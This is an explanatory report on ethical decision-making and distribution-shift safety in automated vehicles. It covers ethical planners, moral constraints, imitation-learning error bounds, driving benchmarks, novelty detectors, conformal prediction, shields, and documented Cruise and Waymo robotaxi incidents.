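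The planner calculated these risks with the same model it used to minimise them, so the result mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The collisions that occurred in the simulations are a more independent test, and in those the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists. The team attributes the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of crashes. There is therefore much better evidence that the ethical planner reduces the estimated risk to pedestrians and cyclists than that it reduces their injuries.

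The simulated road users also moved in fixed ways and did not react to the car, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the evaluation. They did not recommend particular weights or a maximum risk, which they think society should agree on. The ethical goal functions discussed earlier would be one way to do that.

### A moral constraint instead of a moral score

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, object to combining a task and an ethical theory in one objective. A small change to the objective can greatly change what the car does, as the exponent *γ* did in the example. It also forces developers to convert things with no common unit, such as minutes and duties, into one number. They therefore keep the two apart:

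$$\text{maximise } V^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho(\pi)$$

Here *π* is a policy, which assigns an action to every state the car can be in. $V^{\pi}$ measures how well the policy completes the task, and *ρ* is a moral principle that the policy either satisfies or violates. The task model is a Markov decision process, which lists the states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each transition.

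The researchers wrote three simplified moral principles. The first, based on divine command theory, lists forbidden states and rejects any policy with a chance of entering them. The second, based on duties that can conflict, assigns a penalty to each neglected duty and keeps the expected total penalty below a set tolerance. The third, based on virtue ethics, allows an action only if a moral exemplar has taken it in the same state.

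The method was tested on a simulated car choosing routes and speeds in a small city. Without a moral principle, the car took the shortest route at 10 mph over the limit. The loss in task performance caused by a principle is called the price of morality. Across three trips, this loss was 15 to 20% when the car was forbidden to exceed the limit, and 21 to 28% when it was also forbidden to drive at the limit among many pedestrians. When the car imitated exemplars who also avoided highways and crowded places, the loss was 30% on one trip and 94% on another.

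Keeping the moral requirements separate also helped developers. Seven experts in planning and robotics had to ensure that the car never sped among many pedestrians, and that it sped among few or drove at the speed limit among many no more than once on average. When they wrote this as a constraint, every policy met the requirements and was as fast as the requirements allowed. When they tried to achieve it by adjusting rewards, most policies were either too aggressive or needlessly slow. Writing the constraint took 24 minutes on average, while adjusting the rewards took 45. The sample was small, but the difference in quality was clear.

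The forbidden states in this experiment were combinations of speed and pedestrian traffic, which the car can control by slowing down. A developer could not forbid "hitting a pedestrian" in the same way. The principle requires the chance of a forbidden state to be zero, and nearly any drive has some chance of hitting a pedestrian, so no useful policy would comply. Svegliato and colleagues call a system unrealizable if no policy satisfies its moral principle, and they leave it to the developer to reconsider the model or the principle.

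A constraint on risk avoids this problem but depends on the same estimates as a cost function. In the example, a rule that nobody may face a risk above 0.05 excludes path A and permits path B. But if the pedestrian's true risk is 1.5 times the estimate, it is 0.0525 on path B, and neither path complies. The software would still drive path B and record that it had obeyed the rule. The researchers stress that compliance in the real world is only as good as the model, the moral principle and the information supplied with it. They suggest that owners' manuals should state what the car's ethics leave out, such as wildlife.

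Some theories also require the car to consider how its actions affect each person around it. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein extend the method to these theories in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*. When two lanes merge, for example, a utilitarian principle could require the car to minimise everyone's total driving time, so it would need a model of every other driver. Listing the people makes developers less likely to forget a group. Without such a list, they may write a duty to stay in lane that protects motorists but doesn't account for cyclists, roadworkers and ambulances. But in some cases the computation needed for the constraint grows exponentially with the number of people. If each person could be in any of ten states, six people would have a million possible combinations.

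### A supervisor based on human reasons

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) adds a software supervisor to an ordinary planner. The supervisor checks whether the car's behaviour still fits the reasons of the people concerned and triggers a new plan when it does not. They built the software for overtaking a cyclist, the subject of expert interviews that Suryana led earlier.

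The supervisor scores the car from 0 to 1 on behalf of a road policymaker, a cyclist and the person in the car. The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line. The cyclist's score falls when the car is within 8 m, and falls further if it stays that close for more than five seconds. The score for the person in the car starts to fall after ten seconds spent within 12 m of the cyclist. For example, if *t* is the time spent that close behind, the score after ten seconds is

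$$R_{driver}=e^{-0.2(t-10)}$$

If any score falls below 0.7, the planner looks for a new path and may temporarily give less weight to the rule against crossing the line.

In the single simulated scenario, the ordinary planner stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist for about 11 seconds, until the score for the person inside the car fell below the threshold. It then crossed the line, overtook and reached its goal in 18 seconds. All the scores returned to 1 once the car was back in its lane.

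This shows that the trigger works, but it gives little reason to think that the car was right to overtake. By the researchers' formula, the policymaker's score also falls below 0.7 when the car is about 1.8 m over the line, so overtaking satisfies one person's threshold but may breach another's. Suryana and colleagues say that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between values or capture how drivers judge oncoming traffic or visibility on hilly roads. The scores do help explain the new plan by showing whose reasons prompted it.

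The three approaches need different things in advance:

| Approach | What developers must supply | An example of what they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical planner (Geisslinger and colleagues) | Predictions of movement, a harm formula, weights and a maximum risk | A scooter rider who moves faster than predicted |
| Moral constraint (Svegliato and colleagues) | All states and actions, their probabilities, and a moral principle | A state that is not in the model, such as an animal on the road |
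| Human-reasons supervisor (Suryana and colleagues) | The people concerned, a formula for each one's reasons, and thresholds | A pedestrian whose reasons have no score |

The supervisor needs the least information about probabilities because another planner chooses the path. It therefore depends on that planner to determine whether the new path is safe.

### Do uncertain outcomes defeat moral planning?

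Trolley cases assume that each action has a known result, but Goodall points out that nobody can confidently predict the result of any but the most catastrophic crashes. A drunk passenger is twice as likely to die in a crash as a sober one, and a 70-year-old three times as likely as a 20-year-old. The car's information is uncertain too. It might estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. The trolley problem has no equivalent to deciding whether to change lanes based on these estimates.

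A developer can fix in advance how the car chooses, even though they cannot fix whom it will hit. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes a bus that veers into the car's lane on a bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash only if the bus moves back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head-on crash has a severity of 40 and a failed attempt to squeeze past has a severity of 100. Squeezing past then has a lower expected severity than a head-on crash if the bus has more than a 60% chance of moving back. The best choice under the same rule therefore depends on that probability. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally.

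In *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, Héder (2020) argues that designers do not choose a rule for a well-defined case, because they cannot be sure how the car will represent the case or what it will do. Some of the reasons are physical. A pale grey car may hit more people than an otherwise identical bright yellow one because pedestrians notice it later. Processors slow down when they overheat, so the same car may recognise the same scene less well on a hot day. And if the car swerves to avoid someone, that person may jump the same way.

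His objection also applies to planners that calculate risk. Their probabilities come from training data, which companies collect mainly where their early customers live and drive. Elsewhere, the probabilities may be only roughly right or completely wrong. Even a planner with carefully chosen weights can then distribute the real risk quite differently from what its developers intended, as in the two-path example. Héder concludes that engineers have to find out how a system behaves by testing it with people, and that it may still behave unexpectedly in cases they have not tested.

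By these arguments, designers cannot fix outcomes in advance, but their choice of weights still matters. A planner that counts a pedestrian's risk at half its estimated value will treat pedestrians worse on average unless its errors happen to offset the lower weight. But the less reliable the estimates are, the weaker the case for fine-grained calculations over simple default rules.

### The cost of exact calculation

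Even with perfect information, a car could lack the time to find the morally best plan. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how much computation ethical theories require. If an oracle instantly gave the moral value of anything the car might do, the software could easily find the best of *n* single actions by consulting it *n* times. But the value of a plan may depend on how its actions combine and in what order they occur. If a plan can use each action at most once, four possible actions make 64 ordered plans. Twenty make about 6.6 × 10¹⁸, which would take a computer about 210 years to check at a billion per second.

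Without an oracle, the software must also work out what causes what. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can calculate exact probabilities in every network of causes, or even approximate them to a guaranteed accuracy. Software can do the calculation quickly if the network has a simple enough structure, but the real situation may not have such a structure.

Roff reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of robot control. A car that cannot observe everything has to plan with a partially observable Markov decision process, which assigns a probability to each state the car might be in. Such problems quickly become too large to solve exactly, so engineers simplify the model or search for good policies with approximate methods. Neither approach guarantees that the car's choice is the best one.

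Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and that developers should aim for the best result their limited resources allow. This rules out exact optimisation but still allows approximate moral planning. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues considers only the paths it has generated, so it may miss a better one, but the calculation is manageable. With 500 paths and ten road users (invented numbers), it calculates 5,000 risks and compares 45 pairs of people on each path. The worst case of a general problem may never arise on the road, and Stenseke cautions that complexity analysis reveals little about a particular car unless it is based on what that car can do.

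### Leaving the weights unstated

Keeping ethics out of the planner would not avoid these difficulties, because every planner distributes risk, including one whose developers never considered the matter. Goodall discusses a patent for a car that, when driving between a large truck and a small car on a freeway, moves away from the truck and closer to the small car to minimise the total risk. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without anyone having asked them. Staying in the centre of the lane would also be a choice, with a different distribution of risk.

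The overtaking simulation also depends on an unstated weighting of time saved against danger. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation valued saved travel time at $13.30 per person per hour and the prevention of a death at $9.4 million, figures that Goodall quotes. At those rates, the 17 seconds the car saved by overtaking were worth about six cents, which would justify raising the chance of a death by about one in 150 million. The supervisor's thresholds also imply a trade-off between waiting and danger, but nobody can work out its size from them.

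A stated price is easier to criticise, and Goodall himself criticises it. Officials use the value of preventing a death, $9.4 million, to choose between safety improvements, but it does not entitle anyone to kill a person by paying that sum. Goodall suggests that the weight on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely, rather than in proportion to the risk. One person's 10% risk of death would then count for more than a 1% risk to each of ten people, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

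## What does distribution shift do to a learned driver and its safeguards?

The ethical planner of Geisslinger and colleagues scores paths with formulas that people wrote. Many developers instead train a neural network to drive by imitating an expert, which may be a human or a program that already drives well. In the simplest version, called behaviour cloning, they record what the expert saw and did, then train the network to predict the expert's actions from what the expert saw, so nobody has to write rules or weights. But the recordings contain only situations that the expert got into, and a good driver's recordings include few in which the car is in trouble.

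### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned driver steers slightly too far to the right on a straight road. The next camera image shows the road from a little off centre, a view that is rare in the recordings because the expert kept to the middle. The network is less accurate on this view, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the car moves further from anything in its training data. The car's own steering caused this distribution shift, since the road, weather and traffic have not changed.

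In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) set out the classical bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. A task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert meets, the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability *ε*. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)\leq J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

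where $J(\hat\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's. The learner can make its first mistake at any of the *T* steps, with a probability of about *ε* each time, and in the worst case it then pays the full cost at every step that remains. If errors did not compound, the extra cost would be at most about *Tε*. With *T* = 100 and *ε* = 0.001, the two figures are 10 and 0.1.

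The figure of 10 is an upper bound, so the actual extra cost may be lower. Here, a driver that incurred the full cost from its first mistake until the end of the task would have an extra cost of about 4.9, and one that got back on course within a few steps would have much less. However, Ross and colleagues note that in some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of *T*. The error rate *ε* also applies only to the conditions of the recordings. If fog raises it to 0.01, the bound rises to 100, the maximum cost of the whole task, and no longer rules anything out.

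Their remedy is a form of corrective training called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner drives, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. Developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the network on everything and repeat. The data then include off-centre views and show how to steer back to the middle. If the learner has error rate *ε* in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. If *u* is 5, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.5. But if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, as when a car drives off a bridge, *u* may be as large as *T* and the bound is no better than before. Corrective training also puts a half-trained driver in control, which does no harm in the two video games where the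 researchers demonstrated it, one of them a racing game.

Researchers have since disagreed about how much errors compound when the learner has only recordings. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a network heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. If the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to *T*. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the walk once they had scaled the reward to be independent of length.

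For continuous actions such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert is simple and the system is stable. An error that grows by 5% per step, for example, is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth.

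*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains why the two results are compatible. The reassuring result requires the learner to match the expert more exactly than is feasible with continuous controls, where even a very slightly different steering angle is a different action. Driving has continuous controls, so the pessimistic result is more relevant, although it concerns specially constructed problems and doesn't show how fast errors grow on an ordinary road. The paper's two remedies are to have the network commit to several actions at a time and to collect demonstrations that explore beyond the expert's normal course.

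### An early test with unfamiliar roads

Unfamiliar surroundings can cause trouble before the car makes any mistake of its own. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) built a set of test scenes called CARNOVEL in the CARLA simulator. They trained imitation models on one simulated town and tested them on roundabouts, hills and turns that were not right angles, none of which appeared in the training data.

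Their method trains several networks on the same kind of data. Each network *k* gives a plan *y* a score, $\log q_k(y)$, for how likely an expert would be to drive it. In familiar scenes the networks tend to agree. In unfamiliar ones their scores diverge, so the variance of the scores serves as a warning. The planner can also take the disagreement into account by choosing the plan whose lowest score is highest:

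$$y^*=\arg\max_y\,\min_k\,\log q_k(y)$$

Suppose three networks score one plan at −1, −1 and −20 and another at −4, −5 and −4. Two of the three give the first plan a higher score, but the third rates it as something an expert would almost never do. The worst-case rule therefore picks the second plan. A milder rule picks whichever plan has the best average score.

| Share of trials completed without an infraction | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
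|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Several networks, average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Several networks, worst score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The standard errors reach 14 percentage points, so the gain on turns is uncertain. The gain on roundabouts is clearer, but even the best version failed there more often than it succeeded.

Filos and colleagues also collected 50 scenes per method that had ended in a crash and looked at the warning signal four seconds earlier. The variance among the networks was a useful predictor of the crash, but a single network's own score was not. However, networks trained on similar data can all make the same mistake, and the variance is then low even though they are wrong.

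In a further version, the car requests help from an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold, and retrains on the answer while driving. The success rate rose with the number of demonstrations on the hardest tasks. But the method needs many examples, and retraining tends to erase what the car learned before. The researchers left both problems open. The expert in the tests was the simulator's autopilot, which could answer at any moment, while a passenger who has to take over within four seconds may not be able to respond in time.

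### Current benchmarks

Many driving benchmarks test models on the kinds of scenario they trained on, so a high score may reflect memorisation. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) addresses this with 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. One route in each pair contains a standard scenario. The other keeps the same location and traffic but makes one unfamiliar change, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or removing the warning sign from a construction site. Any loss of performance on the second route is due to that change.

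In tests of seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to its value on the familiar routes. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) presents a comparison that adds several newer models. The table shows some of its success rates.

| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22% |
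| SimLingo | Camera, generates language | 79.3% | 55.0% | 31% |
| BLUE | Camera, sometimes generates language | 84.0% | 59.0% | 30% |
| BevAD | Cameras | 83.3% | 68.7% | 18% |
| TFv6 | Camera and lidar | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24% |
| BridgeDrive | Camera and lidar | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21% |
| Rule-based program | Exact data from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% | 2% |

BridgeDrive has the highest success rate of the learned models, but it fails five times as often on unfamiliar routes as on familiar ones. The rule-based program in the last row shows that the scenes are solvable. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended that program to handle these specific scenes, so its result is not evidence that rules generalise better than learning.

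One scenario puts a large wall across the road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road printed on it. The four models that scored best on familiar routes all fell from almost perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, whose lidar measures distance and should reveal the wall whatever is printed on it. When the researchers removed the main warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++ completely stopped avoiding the site. PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives every object's exact position from the simulator, did the same when the researchers removed the traffic cones. These models had apparently learned to change lanes at a familiar sign or row of cones without checking whether the lane was free.

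The size of the drop depended on what the scene required. The combined score of those four models fell by 7.2% on average where the car only had to slow down or stop for something that looked different, by about 34% where it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 53.6% where it needed behaviour that was rare in training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. In unclear situations, the models tended to continue along the lane.

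The choice of score also affects how cars rank. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. If a collision cuts the score by 40%, a car that hits an obstacle and finishes the route scores 60, while one that stops halfway and waits scores 50. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) criticises how this score ranks cars that force their way past obstacles. The success rate doesn't reward the collision, because it counts both cars as failures, but it also gives the careful car no credit for stopping.

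All these results come from simulation, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results transfer directly to real roads. They consider robustness in the simulator necessary but not sufficient for robustness outside it.

### Novelty detectors and thresholds

If a learned driver is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, an obvious safeguard is a second program that recognises such inputs. Sikar and Garcez review several ways to score how unfamiliar an input is. The simplest uses the highest probability that a network assigns to any class, which tends to be lower for unfamiliar images. Another measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from the average for each known class, allowing for how much each class normally varies. The first method fails when the network is confidently wrong. Both depend on what the network has learned to represent. If it maps a scooter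 rider to almost the same internal values as a pedestrian, the distance will be small and the second method may not flag the rider as unfamiliar.

The two researchers propose a threshold on the measured shift, beyond which the car must stop or hand over to a human. They compare the brightness of the pixels in a new image with that in a training image. If *P* and *Q* give the share of pixels at each brightness value, the overlap is

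$$H(P,Q)=\sum_x\min\big(P(x),Q(x)\big)$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. In their simulated steering test, the safe limit was somewhere between 40 and 80 units of added brightness. For two pairs of frames, the overlap was 0.63 and 0.37 with 40 units added, and 0.28 and 0.16 with 80 added. A threshold of about a third would separate these cases, though only narrowly.

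The method works here because the researchers knew which shift to expect and could measure its effect on steering. A pedestrian in a strange costume might change only 1% of the pixels and hardly affect the overlap, while dusk changes nearly all of them and may be harmless. The printed wall is even harder to detect because it shows an ordinary road at ordinary brightness. A threshold tuned on fog and glare can't be relied on to detect a hazard that leaves the measured quantity unchanged.

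False alarms limit every detector of this kind. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these but flags 1% of ordinary scenes. Then more than 99% of its alarms are false. If developers raise the threshold to avoid frequent stops, the detector misses more dangerous scenes. Filos and colleagues set their threshold to achieve a chosen miss rate on a validation set, but that rate holds only if the unfamiliar scenes on the road resemble those in the set.

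### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to a network's predictions and guarantees how often the truth falls inside it. To apply it to pedestrians, developers could collect *n* cases in which the network predicted where a person would be in one second, measure the error in each and sort the errors by size. For a chosen failure rate *α*, they take the error at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ in the list, rounded up, as the margin *q*. The error $e_{new}$ in the next case then satisfies

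$$P(e_{new}\leq q)\geq 1-\alpha$$

With 99 cases and a failure rate of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that is 0.8 m, the planner keeps clear of a circle of radius 0.8 m around each predicted position, and the person will be inside the circle at least 90% of the time. This holds for any network, though a poor one gets a wide margin.

The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. Distribution shift breaks this condition. Suppose scooter riders appear in a city where the developers collected data only on pedestrians, and half of the riders end up outside the 0.8 m circle. If riders make up a fifth of the people ahead of the car, overall coverage falls from 90% to 82%. The software cannot detect the change from the margin alone.

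Even without a shift, 90% is an average over all cases, so coverage might be 95% for adults and 60% for children. Consecutive frames from one drive are also not exchangeable, because they resemble each other. A thousand frames from one sunny afternoon therefore provide far less assurance than a thousand separate encounters.

Statisticians have extended the method to handle some shifts. One extension gives more weight to old cases of kinds that have become more common. It works if developers know how much more common each kind has become, but it can't help with kinds that are missing from the data. Another extension widens the margin after each miss and narrows it after a run of successes. This keeps the long-run rate of misses near the target even when conditions change, but the car has to make some errors before the margin adjusts, and one of those errors could be a collision.

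### Shields

A shield is a program between the driving software and the controls that blocks unsafe actions. It typically computes in advance which actions are safe in each state of a simplified model, whereas the verification layer of Pek and colleagues checks a planned path. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), develops two types of shield for simulated cars.

A deterministic shield treats driving as a game between the car and its surroundings. A state is safe if the car has a strategy that avoids a collision whatever its surroundings do within the model's rules, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of the safe states. A probabilistic shield uses a Markov decision process and limits the probability of a collision. Cano Córdoba built one for automated parking, using models of the car and a pedestrian, and compared it with automatic emergency braking.

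Earlier deterministic shields required up-to-date information about the surroundings, which is unrealistic because sensor data take time to arrive. The shield in Cano Córdoba's thesis also allows for this delay, by choosing actions that are safe in every state the car might have reached since the last observation.

A shield's safety proof covers only the model it is based on. Suppose the shield allows for a delay of 0.2 s. At 15 m/s, the car travels 3 m in that time. If an overloaded processor extends the delay to 0.5 s, the car travels 7.5 m, so it may be 4.5 m closer to an obstacle than the shield allows for. The shield might then permit an acceleration that it would have blocked if it had accounted for the actual delay.

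Like an ethical planner, a probabilistic shield can underestimate a risk. It then permits a dangerous action without raising an alarm. If the car enters a state outside the model's safe set, there may be no safe action left. A shield also depends on perception to identify other road users correctly, as a verifier does.

### An unusual input and a safe action

Even a perfect novelty detector would not determine what the car should do. Filos and colleagues note that detecting a shift is not enough for recovery, because the car has to commit to some action. In the benchmark by Gerstenecker and colleagues, the car should stop and wait at a blocked road, follow at a distance or safely overtake a group of pedestrians walking along the lane, and drive on if there is a mailbox on the centre line. A detector could flag all three scenes as unusual, but a car that responded to every alarm in the same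 way would get at least one of them wrong.

The results also show that whether a model recognises an object correctly does not determine whether it chooses a safe action. At one blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle in its way but planned to continue at full speed. In another scene, it gave a badly parked car the wrong orientation but still got around it. PlanT 2.0 swerved to avoid a mailbox that was not in its path and risked hitting other vehicles.

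*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a layer that tries to supply the missing action. The layer runs on top of an existing driving model and corrects the model's account of the scene, for example when the model has missed a pedestrian or an animal. It also plans a way around a blockage or waits for it to clear. In tests, it raised the driving scores of all three models, and the gains were larger on unfamiliar routes than on familiar ones. When the car had to steer around an obstacle in a tight space, however, many of the avoided collisions ended with the car stopped because the layer found no acceptable way past. Stopping is much better than crashing, but it leaves the journey unfinished, and a stopped car can be a hazard.

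### Will more data or better reasoning solve it?

There is good reason to think the problem will shrink. A scene stops being unfamiliar once the training data contains enough examples of it, as has presumably happened with electric scooters. Developers can also generate scenes that are too rare or dangerous to record. For instance, driving software crashed less often after training on the crash scenarios of Ruan and colleagues. The drop was also small in scenes that only required braking, which suggests that models can learn a general response to something ahead of them.

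The best evidence for this view comes from corrective training. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trains a model further on situations that arose while it was driving, including the moments before an expert took over. The resulting model performed about as well as SimLingo on familiar Fail2Drive routes, and its success rate on unfamiliar ones was about 11 percentage points higher. Although the standard CARLA scenarios include no blocked roads, the model slowed down and stopped at them, while SimLingo often kept its speed and hit the blocking vehicle. The researchers hypothesize that the model learned the general habit of slowing down when something blocks its way.

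But better models have not closed the gap. Compared with TransFuser++, BridgeDrive fails about three-quarters less often on familiar routes but only about a third less often on unfamiliar ones. None of these comparisons trained the same model on different amounts of data, so they cannot show how much a larger dataset would help. The research models also learned mostly from one simulator, whereas robotaxi companies have data from real fleets. More data can cover more of the rare situations, but Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that testing can never fully resolve the problem of rare scenes.

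Distribution shift also affects programs that generate driving scenarios. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated road user trained to cause crashes that a careful and competent driver, as defined by a standard from UN rules, would have avoided. In the urban traffic used for training, 88.7% of the generated crashes met this condition. Without retraining, the share was 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% at German roundabouts. Part of the decline may come from the standard, because its reference driver responds only by braking, which resolves fewer conflicts on a curve. The scenarios are meant for testing, but the decline would also matter if they were used for training, because a car learns little from crashes that nobody could have avoided.

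Results so far give limited support to the idea that models that reason in words could work out what to do in a scene that no dataset contains. The vision-language-action models now used in driving research describe the scene in words before they choose an action. Ling and colleagues ran one such model, SimLingo, with and without its language step on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a standard CARLA benchmark. Language clearly improved driving on 14.5% of the routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. Their system, BLUE, adds a small network that decides frame by frame whether SimLingo should generate language. This raised the success rate on Bench2Drive from 67.3% to 76.2% and cut the average time per frame from 1.4 s to 0.55 s. On the unfamiliar routes of Fail2Drive, BLUE gained only four points, and the relative drop from familiar routes hardly changed.

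A model's descriptions of the scene can also be wrong when they are needed most. When pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo often described a car or a cyclist that was not there, and it collided in 87% of the trials. SimLingo is small by current standards. A larger model might describe the scene correctly, but it would still have to do so quickly enough for a moving car.

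## What happened when robotaxis met situations their designers had not covered?

Robotaxis carry passengers with no driver on board, and on public roads they meet the kind of unfamiliar scenes that benchmarks simulate. In the United States their failures are documented, because a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The notice counts as a recall even if every car has already received a software update that fixes the defect.

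NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes a May 2025 recall by Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Waymo's software had sometimes failed to detect thin barriers such as chains and gates, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes without injuries. Waymo had updated all 1,212 cars months before it filed the recall. Companies write their own recall notices, so the notice gives Waymo's view of the cause. Most of the public record concerns Waymo, which has by far the largest driverless fleet in the United States.

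### Uber and Cruise

After the 2018 Tempe crash, Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through its revised software. Uber told the NTSB that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The replay showed that the changes dealt with that crash, but not how the software would have handled a different one.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, after which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. As the car did so, it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that a side camera had her legs in view, and that the software briefly detected them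 but did not track her.

Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. But the rule is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software did not check for that. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the car would remain stopped after a collision like this one. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so Cruise never tested the change on the road for long.

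### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped, but then drove around the front of it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the car passing close to children getting off on one side of the bus and then passing the extended stop arm on the other.

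Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had a rule against impeding priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025 the company released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. Using these predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

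The car had therefore recognised the bus and begun to obey the right rule, but a second rule overrode the first. In rulebook terms, the priority between the two was wrong. Nobody had noticed because the rules had not clashed in this way until the prediction software changed, though neither rule had changed. To catch the problem, the engineers would have had to check the rules for conflicts after every change to the software that determines when each rule applies.

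Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated the fleet with software that no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Its chief safety officer told the broadcaster KSAT that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

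The fault does not account for every case. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and a software release from late August could not have caused any that happened before it. The Austin school district counted 19 cases in the autumn term, one of them while a student was still in the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five came after Waymo had assured the district the problem was fixed. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travelled to and from school. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined, according to Wilkins's *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*.

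A case from 12 January 2026, two months after the update, had a different cause. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Stopping and checking with a person was the correct response to an uncertain case, but this safeguard failed because the person's answer was wrong.

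On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

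The update clearly did not end the problem, but the count does not rule out a reduction, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and the period after the update lasted nearly a year. Waymo's reply is only moderately reassuring, because those months include a summer without school buses and violations lead to citations only if somebody notices them.

### Dark traffic lights

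Waymo cars came to a halt in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, one of a series of problems listed in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The cars' specification did cover this situation. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. With lights out across much of the city, so many cars asked at once that the answers were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo also said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

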